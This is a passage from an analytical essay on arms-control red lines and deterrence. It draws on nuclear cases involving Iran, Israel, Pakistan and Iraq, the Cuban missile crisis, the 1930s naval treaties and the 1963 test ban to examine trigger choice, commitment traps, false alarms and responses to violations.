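For a government that wants to deter a violation, the choice of which act will trigger its response can matter as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that a state would gain 10 units from a violation and that its rival would respond to nine in ten of the breaches it detected. If the trigger is a nuclear test, which the rival would detect 95 percent of the time, a penalty of 2 units is enough to deter it. If the trigger is the secret assembly of a weapon, which the rival would detect only 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to be more than 27 units.

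The state may also find a way to profit without triggering the response. If it can gain 6 of the 10 units by stopping just short of the forbidden act, it will go at least that far, however heavy the penalty for going further.

### Four weaknesses

Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller argue in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017) that a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, and that a state can use each weakness to advance its nuclear programme while limiting the punishment. They draw their evidence from the history of nuclear programmes, including those of Israel, India, Pakistan and Iran.

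A small step across an arbitrary line looks much like a step just short of it, because the line marks no natural dividing point. Schelling called such dividing points salient, and observed that "no gas" is an easier rule for two armies to keep than "some gas", because once some gas is allowed, either army can ask why slightly more is not. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited its stock of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, to 130 tonnes, and in November 2016 inspectors found 130.1 tonnes. Few governments would end an agreement over a tenth of a tonne, and a numerical cap on the computing power used to train an AI model would invite similarly small violations.

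If a line is imprecise, a state can cross it and claim that it has not. In the 1960s Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what this meant. Rabin suggested that a country introduced a weapon only by testing or announcing it, while Warnke thought that possessing one was enough. On Rabin's reading, Israel could build an arsenal and keep its promise. The agreement with Iran left similar room for argument because it allowed complaints of "significant non-performance" without defining the term.

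If a line is unverifiable, a state can cross it in secret. Syria disguised a reactor at al-Kibar well enough that construction was far advanced before Israel identified and bombed it in 2007. Even in hindsight, scholars sometimes disagree about whether a state crossed a line. Altman and Miller compare two data sets on nuclear programmes. One classifies Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having pursued nuclear weapons, and the other classifies them as having only explored the idea. Governments that threatened to punish any state that "pursues" nuclear weapons would face the same disagreement, with less evidence and less time to resolve it.

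If the trigger covers only one route to a bomb, a state can take another. In the 1970s the United States tried hard to stop Pakistan from buying a French plant for separating plutonium, and France dropped the sale in 1978. By then Pakistan was already building centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that bombs need.

A line can be explicit but imprecise, and the weaknesses are matters of degree. Altman and Miller also caution that a state may cross a weak line for reasons unrelated to the line's weakness. In 1984, for instance, President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. The limit was precise, and American officials learned that Pakistan had exceeded it. But aid continued until 1990, largely because Washington wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and better wording would not have changed this.

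### Five lines for a nuclear programme

The four tests give roughly these results for five lines that a government might draw.

| Trigger | Salient? | Precise? | Verifiable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium to 90 percent | Fairly, as the usual level for weapons | Yes | Yes at inspected plants, poorly elsewhere | No, material at 60 percent can pile up |
| Holding enough enriched uranium for one bomb | Weakly | Partly, since experts dispute the amount | Yes at inspected plants, poorly elsewhere | No, centrifuges can multiply |
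| Expelling inspectors | Yes | Yes for expulsion, no for obstruction | Yes, at once | No, secret sites can operate meanwhile |
| Building a weapon | Yes | No, the parts can lie unassembled | Poorly | No, everything short of assembly is allowed |
| Testing a weapon | Very | Mostly, though a state may call the test peaceful | Yes, except perhaps for very small tests | No, a state can stockpile untested weapons |

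The most conspicuous violations happen latest. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but by then the state has a working design and may have hidden material for several more bombs. Enrichment happens earlier, while other states can still stop the programme, but a response to it has to be tied to a numerical threshold, and it can be unclear whether a state has crossed one. In early 2023, inspectors in Iran found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation. A government that had promised to act at 80 percent would have had to decide whether a few particles counted.

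Treating the expulsion of inspectors as a trigger is useful because it protects the inspections that other triggers depend on. A limit of 90 percent enrichment is verifiable only if inspectors can visit the plant, and they have to visit often if the state could finish the enrichment in weeks. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* reports a proposal for daily visits to Iran's enrichment sites for this reason. But obstruction is poor evidence of a weapons programme. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, warns against reading too much into a refusal to cooperate, which American intelligence did in 2002 when it concluded that Iraq still had forbidden weapons.

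### "No weapon" and "no capability"

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew the best-known line on enrichment at the United Nations in September 2012, using a marker pen on a cartoon of a bomb. In *The Red Line*, he divided Iran's work into low, medium and high enrichment and placed the limit before the end of the medium stage. In practice, the limit was enough uranium enriched to about 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following spring or summer.

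He based his choice on verification and the means of response. Enrichment took years in large plants that outsiders could see and attack, whereas Iran could make a detonator within months in a workshop the size of a classroom. By the time Iran was assembling a weapon, other countries might not know where to strike. Lebovic adds that Israel needed an earlier line than the United States did because its air force lacked American refuelling capacity and bunker-busting bombs. A government's choice of trigger therefore depends partly on how long its own response would remain effective.

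The drawing did not make the line clear to everyone. Netanyahu said that Iran had done 70 percent of the work, and Good Morning America reported the figure that way. DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* wrongly described it as an enrichment level and placed the red line at 90 percent, which would have let Iran enrich much further. Iranian officials presumably understood the speech better. They kept their stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent below the threshold, even before an interim agreement froze the programme in late 2013. This is some evidence that the line worked, although sanctions and the election of a more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani, could also explain Iran's restraint. Meanwhile, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, which Netanyahu's line did not forbid.

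President Obama preferred to set the line later, at an Iranian nuclear weapon. In a 2013 article, Hymans and Gratias traced his disagreement with Netanyahu to an assumption about nuclear testing. Netanyahu's position treats enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as practically equivalent to a bomb, which makes sense only if the state doesn't need to test its design. Hymans and Gratias thought testing was virtually inevitable for a new nuclear state and found Obama's line easier to defend. In their view, states such as Iran had neither the will nor the ability to deploy weapons secretly without a test, as Israel did. An early line also gives a state that has already crossed it a reason to build the weapon, since others presume it guilty anyway.

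The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built six nuclear weapons without a full test. These cases weaken the argument for making a nuclear test the trigger. Lebovic accepts most of that argument but thinks the strongest objection is that a state could first enrich and hide a large amount of uranium, then test one device and keep the remaining uranium as insurance against attack.

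By late 2021 Iran had made the choice of trigger more urgent. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about a month. A weapon that a missile could carry would probably take another year or two, but inspectors did not track that work. According to *Of Carrots and Sticks* (2021), they urged President Biden to commit to using force if Iran began enriching to 90 percent, because that level was compatible only with making weapons. *Of Carrots and Sticks* rejects the threat of force as delusional and recommends sanctions relief instead.

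Brewer and Miller's line was fairly salient and precise, and inspectors could check it at the known plants, but it was incomplete. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90. Iran stayed at 60, and by May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly nine bombs after further enrichment. Israel attacked the next month, although inspectors had not reported any production at 90 percent.

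### Small steps and accomplished facts

Iran had reached 60 percent enrichment in stages. After the United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, Iran first exceeded the permitted 3.67 percent by enriching to 4.5 percent. It then waited more than a year before resuming enrichment to 20 percent in January 2021, according to *Red Lines Can Help Address Iran's Nuclear Escalation*, published by JINSA, a Washington advocacy group that favours a harder policy towards Iran. Iran began enriching to 60 percent that April.

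Small steps are difficult to answer, as the example from the previous section shows. In that example, the injured state lost 9 units by ignoring a violation (3 of them from the broken promise) and 8 by responding. Suppose the violator divides the act into six steps, each of which reduces the injured state's security by 1 unit. If the state thinks the first step may be the last, it would lose only 4 units by ignoring that step alone, including the 3 from the broken promise. Once it has let that step pass, it would lose 5 more units by ignoring the other five, still less than the 8 it would lose by responding. A government that knew all six steps were coming would have responded to the first, but it can rarely know this.

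States take land from one another in repeated small steps less often than is commonly thought. Altman and Miller found only a few cases since 1918. The method suits a nuclear programme better because enrichment and stockpiles can grow gradually.

A violator can also use a fait accompli, taking the whole gain before anyone can prevent it and leaving the other side to accept the result or start a fight. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that states have gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a neighbour until it gave the land up. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. This fits the reasoning that ambiguity encourages seizure, since seizing such a place is less likely to provoke war, but the share alone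 does not prove it, because many disputed places have stayed quiet. *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, published by South Asian Voices, objects that the theory assumes both sides are reluctant to use force first, which does not describe India and Pakistan.

In a briefing published by the American research company NSI (2018), Altman called clear declarations "no panacea" against a fait accompli. Altman often preferred tripwires, despite the risk that deploying troops would provoke the other side. Permanent cameras and resident inspectors can serve a similar purpose in arms control, because a violator has to remove or deceive them before it can move quickly, although they cannot stop the violation.

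### How much to say

A precise line tells a potential violator how far it can safely go. Lebovic warns that the violator may "snuggle up to the line", and that the government that drew the line may later have to act mainly to protect its credibility. President Obama faced this difficulty over Syria's chemical weapons, even though he had specified neither the amount that would count nor the response.

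The line must still permit some conduct, however, because a state has no reason to stop at it if it expects to be punished whether or not it crosses. When Russia threatened Ukraine, Altman and Powers opposed imposing sanctions in advance for this reason in *When Redlines Fail*. They wanted Washington to promise the heaviest sanctions if Russia invaded and the lightest if it did not.

A vague threshold may make a state keep further away from it, but it can also stop a state from complying when it wants to. In 2019 the Trump administration declared that it would not accept any shortening of the year Iran would need to produce material for a bomb. Brewer and Nephew, in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, called this the administration's first real red line on Iran's nuclear programme. In the Arms Control Association's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, they pointed out that Iran could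 hold back only if it knew when it was nearing the threshold. The time needed is an estimate that depends on assumptions about how well the centrifuges run and how the operators arrange them, so Iran could not work out Washington's figure just by counting its own centrifuges.

A government can name the prohibited act precisely while leaving its response vague. Altman studied eleven red lines from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and found that governments often did this. In his statement of 4 September, Kennedy named offensive missiles in Cuba but said only that "the gravest issues would arise". Altman also cites data on economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000, in which 74 percent of threats were specific about the demand and 47 percent about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

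This is good evidence for naming the act exactly but weaker evidence for leaving the response open, since a government may choose vague consequences to keep its own options open rather than because they deter better. Altman's Cuban study also suggests that a government that hesitates after a line is crossed can still trade its restraint for concessions, but only for the short time that the violator still fears retaliation.

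Lebovic's larger objection is that these arguments focus too much on technical measures and too little on what the other state wants. Japan has a more developed nuclear industry than Iran but alarms far fewer governments. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves argued for years about missile numbers and loopholes when they really disagreed about Soviet aims. The numbers mattered much less once Moscow accepted intrusive inspections and deep cuts, even though the structure of its nuclear forces had not yet changed much.

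A state's aims cannot serve as a trigger, because nobody can observe them and the accused state will deny them. But a government's view of those aims should affect where it draws the line and what it offers the other state for staying below it. If Iran's leaders wanted only the option of building a bomb, a line at 90 percent enrichment, with sanctions relief for staying below it, might have satisfied both sides. If they had already decided to build one, they would have learned from the same line how much they could prepare before anyone attacked.

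## How a declared response can worsen a crisis

A state may understand a declared response, believe it and violate the agreement anyway. The declaration then leaves the injured government worse off than silence would have. In the earlier example, a promise to respond raised the loss for doing nothing from 6 units to 9, so responding, with a loss of 8, became the better choice. If the promise fails to deter, the government loses 8 units instead of 6. With these numbers, the promise is worth making only if it cuts the chance of a violation by more than a quarter.

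A declaration can also hurry a violation along, make it harder to stop, or bring punishment on a state that has complied.

### The commitment trap

Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, calls it a "commitment trap" when a leader has to act mainly because he said he would. He was criticising an American policy of hinting that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. An adversary judging such a threat considers the American interests at stake, the likely counter-attack, the president's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the harm to the president's reputation if he does nothing. The adversary can estimate the first four without a threat and will discount what a president says about them, so a threat mainly changes the last. It deters by making retaliation more likely, which means it may also push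 a president into retaliation he would otherwise have avoided.

Sagan's best example is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's warnings of September 1962 came too late, because Soviet leaders had already decided to send the missiles. In October he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. His aides drafted a speech, never delivered, that announced an air attack on the missile sites and justified it partly as a way to show that the United States "means what it says". In the speech he did give, Kennedy made a new threat of full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere. That threat would have put him under great pressure to retaliate if a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders.

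Kennedy had other reasons to act, including the missiles themselves and the congressional elections that November, so it is hard to say how much his September warnings added. The Gulf War of 1991 suggests that leaders can sometimes avoid being bound by their warnings. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq did the last two, but Bush had no particular promise to keep because his letter did not specify the response. He had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation even for a chemical attack. But officials find it hard to stay vague. In March 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that under American policy nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons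 of mass destruction, which went further than the official position.

How tightly a public promise binds an elected leader depends partly on why voters dislike empty threats. In Tomz's experiments, the president who backed down had both made a threat and failed to keep it, so voters could have been objecting to either. In an experiment reported in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

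Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of voters approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent of one who threatens force and uses it, and 45 percent of one who threatens force and backs down. Tomz compared the empty threat with staying out, which here gives a penalty of 15 points. The president loses 8 of those points even if he carries out the threat, so only the other 7 give him a reason to do so. Hawks tend to worry about inconsistency, while doves worry as much about belligerence, so a leader who depends on hawks is probably under more pressure to carry out a threat.

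*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also raises the possibility that voters punish leaders for empty threats simply because they see them as a sign of incompetence. The penalty does not seem to be limited to Americans. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies, including Brazil and Japan, and found that the results generalised well.

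Promises of economic penalties may bind leaders less. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) asked Americans to judge a president who threatened tariffs against a trading partner. Respondents penalised him for making the threat and generally supported backing down. They might feel differently about a country building forbidden weapons, but the result suggests that a speech promising sanctions needs further backing, such as a law.

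A leader who faces a large penalty for backing down may also start more disputes. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates these penalties, called audience costs, for individual countries using a model of repeated crises. In the model, raising one country's audience costs encourages it to start disputes, because its opponent expects it to stand firm. Larger audience costs would nevertheless produce more peace worldwide. This is a reason for an arms-control agreement to bind all parties to respond, because a single bound party might use its position to press weak accusations.

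One remedy is a waiver, which lets an official suspend the response in a particular case but does some political damage, for example by requiring a public explanation or a vote. In the example, if the government loses 1 unit by using the waiver, its total loss from inaction is 7. That is less than the 8 it would lose by responding, so it will always use the waiver and the promise is worthless. If it loses 3 units by using the waiver, its loss from inaction is 9, so it normally responds. If a war elsewhere raised the loss from responding to 12, the government would use the waiver rather than carry out the more damaging response. The violator can exploit this by making the response more damaging to the government, for instance by threatening to cut off trade, until the waiver becomes the better choice.

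Sagan's remedy is to threaten only what the government would be willing to do. He wanted the United States to promise devastating conventional retaliation and de-emphasize nuclear weapons. He admitted that this would give up some deterrence, but thought the tradeoff was probably worthwhile.

### False alarms

The basic model treated compliance as safe. Let f be the chance that inspectors or intelligence agencies wrongly conclude that a complying state has violated the agreement. Assume that a wrongful response costs that state L, the same amount that a violator would lose. Complying is then worth −frL instead of zero, and it is better than violating only if

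G < r[pG + (p − f)L].

With G = 10, L = 15, p = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| f | Chance that a complying state suffers the response | Value of complying | Value of violating | Right-hand side | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −3.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 18% | −2.7 | −3.5 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 27% | −4.05 | −3.5 | 9.45 | No |

Violating is equally unattractive in every row. Deterrence fails in the last row because complying has become even worse than violating, which happens once f passes about 0.26. That threshold depends on the assumption about L. A wrongly accused state that could clear its name quickly might lose only half as much as a real violator, and deterrence would then hold until false alarms were twice as frequent.

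When f is 0.3, the injured states could restore deterrence by making the response certain or by raising the penalty to a little over 17. Either change would raise a complying state's expected loss to about 4.5 units. A government that intends to comply will join only if the agreement is worth more to it than that loss, so harsher enforcement may deter violations partly by driving away states that would have complied.

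Lowering the standard of proof raises both p and f. In this example, it strengthens deterrence only if each additional percentage point of detection brings fewer than about 1.7 points of false alarms. Nobody has reliable figures for either rate. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that were mostly gone, shows how much harm a false alarm can do. An accusation may also rest on a deception. Sagan describes an enemy that disguises its biological attack as the work of a rival so that the United States will punish the rival. Someone could plant evidence of a treaty violation for the same purpose.

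A consultation period gives the accused state time to explain and inspectors time to return. If it reduces f from 0.3 to 0.1, deterrence holds as long as r stays above about 0.74. But r will probably fall too, because the injured states may lose interest during the delay or the accused may divide them. If r drops to 0.7, the right-hand side is 9.45 again and the consultation has gained nothing. An agreement can limit the loss by fixing the length of the consultation. The response could then begin when the consultation ends, unless the parties agree that the accused has complied, though a real violator would still gain the extra weeks.

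### Haste and concealment

A known deadline can encourage the target to finish a weapon sooner. If a government announces that it will attack a facility in six months unless work stops, a state that can finish a weapon in five has a reason to hurry. The incentive is strongest when the target expects the weapon to protect it from the response, or expects to suffer whatever it does. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington group that favours a restrained foreign policy, compares such a state to someone who makes a desperate grab for a gunman's weapon because he is sure he will be shot regardless.

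Each side's attempt to get ahead can then alarm the other. Schelling (1958) examined in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side feared what the other feared, even if both were rational. A declared response could set off a similar process. If the injured state suspects that the violator is racing to finish the weapon, it will want to act before its own deadline, and the violator will hurry more once it suspects this.

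Negotiators can reduce the danger by making any grace period much shorter than the time needed to complete the forbidden work. Sixty days of consultation may be reasonable when a weapon is two years away but reckless when it is two weeks away. Negotiators can also require the accused state to freeze the disputed activity while inspectors check that it has stopped. A visible freeze weakens the response very little, but a mistaken accusation may force a complying state to halt lawful work.

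A target may also respond to the threat by hiding what it has done. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes how South African leaders dismantled their nuclear weapons and between 1989 and 1993 carried out a plan to conceal from inspectors that they had ever built them. After the 1991 war, Iraq consistently admitted only those facts about its forbidden programmes that it thought its enemies already knew. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the cheater's dilemma, in which a state that confesses to an old violation may convince others that it is hiding more and bring on the punishment it hoped to avoid.

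An agreed way back into compliance addresses this by letting a violator declare and dismantle forbidden work in return for a reduced penalty. If the offer remains open after detection, a state can cheat and confess only if caught. In the earlier model, such a violation had a value of +4.6 when L was zero. The offer should therefore end, or at least become much less generous, once inspectors detect the violation. But the violator may not know whether inspectors have detected it, and may stay silent for fear that the offer has already lapsed.

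Showing the violator some of the evidence can resolve that doubt. In negotiations with Libya in 2003, the United States and Britain privately shared intelligence that they had obtained by penetrating the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pauly argues that this helped persuade Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear programme, because his admissions would reveal little new to them. However, a government that shows its evidence may expose its sources. American and British air power also helped to overthrow Qaddafi eight years after the bargain, which weakened later offers of this kind. Iran still accepted limits on its own programme in 2015, so such bargains remained possible.

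### When the target has nothing more to lose

Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" must also mean that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. Pauly calls this implied promise coercive assurance. He argues that governments often weaken it while trying to strengthen the threat, for example by bringing in allies who have further demands and may insist on punishment after the target has complied.

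Saddam Hussein had little reason to accept weapons inspectors in the 1990s because he expected sanctions to continue whether or not he did. Recordings captured after the 2003 invasion show him telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". South Africa's leaders had thought much the same in the 1980s, since they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons.

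Pauly cites several counts that put the success rate of American threats between 18 and 31 percent. He attributes many of the failures to weak assurance, and his cases support this explanation well because they include records of what the targets thought. The low success rates are weaker evidence for it, because governments make threats mostly in disputes where the other side is already determined to resist.

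States can make relief believable by attaching a separate penalty to each demand and giving someone the power to lift it. During the 2015 negotiations, Iran got its nuclear sanctions separated from some of the others. The U.S. Congress has sometimes done the reverse, as in 2017, when it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed on Russia over its interference in the 2016 election. Such a restriction makes the threat of continued sanctions more believable, but it gives the target less reason to expect relief in return for concessions. Governments can reduce this conflict between the threat and the promise of relief by making sanctions hard to waive before the violator complies and easy to lift once inspectors have confirmed that it has.

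Even when relief is available, a state that has already incurred the full penalty loses nothing more by going further. If a first illegal test triggers every available sanction, none remain to deter a second. A graduated response holds part of the penalty in reserve but weakens deterrence of the first violation. In the model without false alarms, a violation worth 10 units is unprofitable only if the penalty is above about 8.5. The injured states have 15 units of penalty available, so they could hold back at most about 6.5 to deter a second violation. If they imposed only 6 at first, the first violation would yield a net gain of 1.4 units.

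Graduated penalties work best when small violations bring small gains, because a light penalty is then enough to deter the first violation. They work badly when the first violation brings most of the benefit, as secretly completing a weapon might. A violator may also accept the lightest penalty and keep committing small violations, so the penalty has to increase with each repetition.

### When both sides have committed themselves

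The target can make its own commitments, such as threatening to expel inspectors or leave the treaty if sanctions return, as Iran did. In the example, the injured government loses 8 units by responding and 9 by letting the violation pass and breaking its promise. A counter-threat that raises the loss from responding to 10 is enough to make it let the violation pass. But if its own law or reputation raises the loss from inaction to 12, it will respond anyway. The target then has to carry out its counter-threat or lose credibility, and both sides suffer from commitments that neither would now choose to make.

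Military counter-commitments are more dangerous because officers may carry them out without consulting anyone. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that he had ordered air and missile commanders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb struck an Iraqi city and they received no orders from above. United Nations inspectors later gathered evidence consistent with a narrower arrangement. Iraq had a special missile unit with 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, and Iraqi officials said the unit had authority to fire if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad.

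On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, in southern Iraq. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Ten days later, a British commando reportedly saw the blast from a very large conventional bomb and announced over an open radio channel that the Americans had "just nuked Kuwait". The Iraqi unit did not fire after either explosion, but Sagan thinks its officers could also have mistaken them for nuclear attacks. He argues that American nuclear threats encourage arrangements like Iraq's. Iraq's example supports his argument only in part, because Saddam described his orders before the Gulf crisis began and directed them at Israel.

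If a government warns its target privately, before either has committed itself publicly, the target can learn what will happen and still have room to retreat. Such a warning may be almost as credible as a public one. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an experiment in which Americans judged a country's resolve in a hypothetical crisis. Public threats were only slightly more effective than private ones, but the respondents were ordinary citizens, not officials of a threatened government.

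In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explains how a government can deter with a danger it does not fully control. Suppose the injured state would lose 6 units by ignoring a violation and 20 in a war. Its threat to start a war deliberately is hard to believe, but it might put its forces on alert, creating a one-in-five risk of a war that neither side intends. Its expected loss from the alert is 4 units, less than the 6 it would lose by ignoring the violation, so the alert is a believable response. A violator that would lose 100 units in such a war faces an expected loss of 20.

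Threatening to go on alert works only if the alert creates a real risk of war and the government can end that risk once the violator complies. The violator has less to fear if the government can remove the danger whenever it likes, but if the government cannot, war may begin after both sides have decided to settle. The alert is just as dangerous when the accusation is wrong, and a state that has done nothing forbidden cannot end the alert by stopping a violation.

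## Answering a violation by matching it or leaving the treaty

A state can also answer a violation by building the forbidden weapon itself, resuming the forbidden tests or leaving the treaty. Such a response is usually restorative in Iklé's sense, so the threat is easy to believe but may do the violator little harm. He may even benefit if he wanted the treaty to end. If its end was worth 3 units to him, the value of a violation answered in this way would rise from 4.6 units in the earlier model to 6.2.

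### Escalator clauses

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part of the treaty, and Britain did not want to be held to its limits if they built more ships. The negotiators therefore wrote Article 21, soon known as the escalator clause. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, a party that thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security could announce the increase it needed and then make it.

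Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the conference. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two more clauses of this kind.

| Clause | Trigger | Permitted response | New decision needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21, 1930 | An outsider's new ships, if a party judges that they affect its security | The party adds the tonnage it has announced, and the others may add in proportion | Yes |
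| Article 4, 1936 | Any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty fails to accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, by 1 April 1937 at the latest | The limit becomes 16 inches | No |
| Article 25, 1936 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits | Any party may exceed them too, after notice and three months for consultation | Yes |

All three clauses dealt mainly with states that had not accepted the relevant limit, so they were not strictly responses to violations. They still show what happens when governments arrange in advance to match a rival.

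Article 21 increased the fleets of the states it was meant to protect. In July 1936, Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap by the end of the year (Papers Past, *Over Age Warships*). The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of its own (Papers Past, *Naval Treaty*). Japan was entitled to a proportionate increase in destroyers but chose submarines, and by December it was keeping 15,598 tons more than its limit, by the *Evening Post*'s count (1936).

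The clause on guns raised the limit automatically after a known deadline, but a government could use the higher limit only if its factories were ready. Cordell Hull reported in *500.A15A5/851a*, an American telegram of early 1937, that Britain was about to tell Tokyo that every other important naval power had accepted 14 inches. Japan still refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. But Britain had needed to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before it had Japan's answer, so it built them with 14-inch guns. Matthew Wright writes in a history on the website Navy General Board that the United States, working to a different schedule, was able to put larger guns on its new ships.

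Article 25 became relevant in February 1938, when Britain, the United States and France asked Japan to deny reports that it was building battleships above the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. In its reply, printed in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan objected that the request implied it was violating treaties it had not signed. It refused to give details and warned that if the others built more, it would have to change its own plans. But the Japanese ambassador in London privately asked which assurances would make escalation unnecessary. According to Johnson's report from the American embassy, *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, the Foreign Office answered that Japan would have to promise that it was building nothing outside the limits, state its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and give warning of any change. British officials thought it probably best to escalate at once and continue talking during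 the three months' notice.

The United States, Britain and France could not prove that Japan had triggered the clause. Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversize ship and based the American case on Japan's refusal to provide information. Britain took the same refusal as confirmation of the reports. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, France said it would exceed the limit only if another European power did.

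On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, telling Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being. Germany signed a parallel agreement the same day. The Soviet Union did so in July, and Italy joined the protocol in December.

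The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. London and Washington had guessed at least 43,000 tons. Their response therefore came too late to deter Japan and fell well short of matching it, but it let the remaining members keep a common limit until the war.

### Readiness to test again

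The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty bound them to the pause, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and two days later it did. By early November it had set off more than 50 explosions, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

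The episode closely resembled the danger Iklé had described in January of that year, although ending a voluntary pause was not a violation. Soviet scientists had prepared in secret while the American testing organisation ran down. The United States managed an underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Moscow gained a lead even though the American response was never much in doubt.

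Announcing the new series in March 1962, President Kennedy said that laboratories could not keep their best scientists on standby, waiting for another country to break an agreement. The following year he accepted a treaty that made this problem permanent. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made their support conditional on four safeguards, and Kennedy confirmed these in a letter to Senate leaders that September:

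- an extensive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or national security required it
- better means of detecting violations

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

These safeguards committed the United States to being able to test but left the decision to the president. This avoided the commitment trap, since a president who chose not to test after a minor Soviet breach would not have broken a promise. Readiness also shortened the delay before a response, which reduced what a violator could gain from a head start.

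Staying ready to resume atmospheric testing was expensive. The United States maintained a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, kept aircraft equipped to drop and measure weapons, and rehearsed whole test operations without nuclear explosions. The underground programme cost far more and included hundreds of tests over the next three decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but because of the concessions made to win Senate approval, it did much less to slow the development of new weapons.

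The Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. The safeguards may have helped, but Moscow had just completed a very large test series and could continue underground, so it had less reason to cheat anyway. Smaller breaches did occur, such as a Soviet underground test in January 1965 that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, which the treaty also forbade. Washington asked for an explanation and left its Pacific base idle. The readiness programme shrank during the 1970s, as memories of 1961 faded and the money had more attractive uses.

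### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1982, the year before the United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar, President Reagan publicly promised to observe the SALT II treaty as long as the Soviet Union did too. The 1979 treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, never entered into force. In June 1985 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to propose responses to Soviet violations of several agreements. On 27 May 1986 he announced that SALT II would no longer bind the United States. That November, the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

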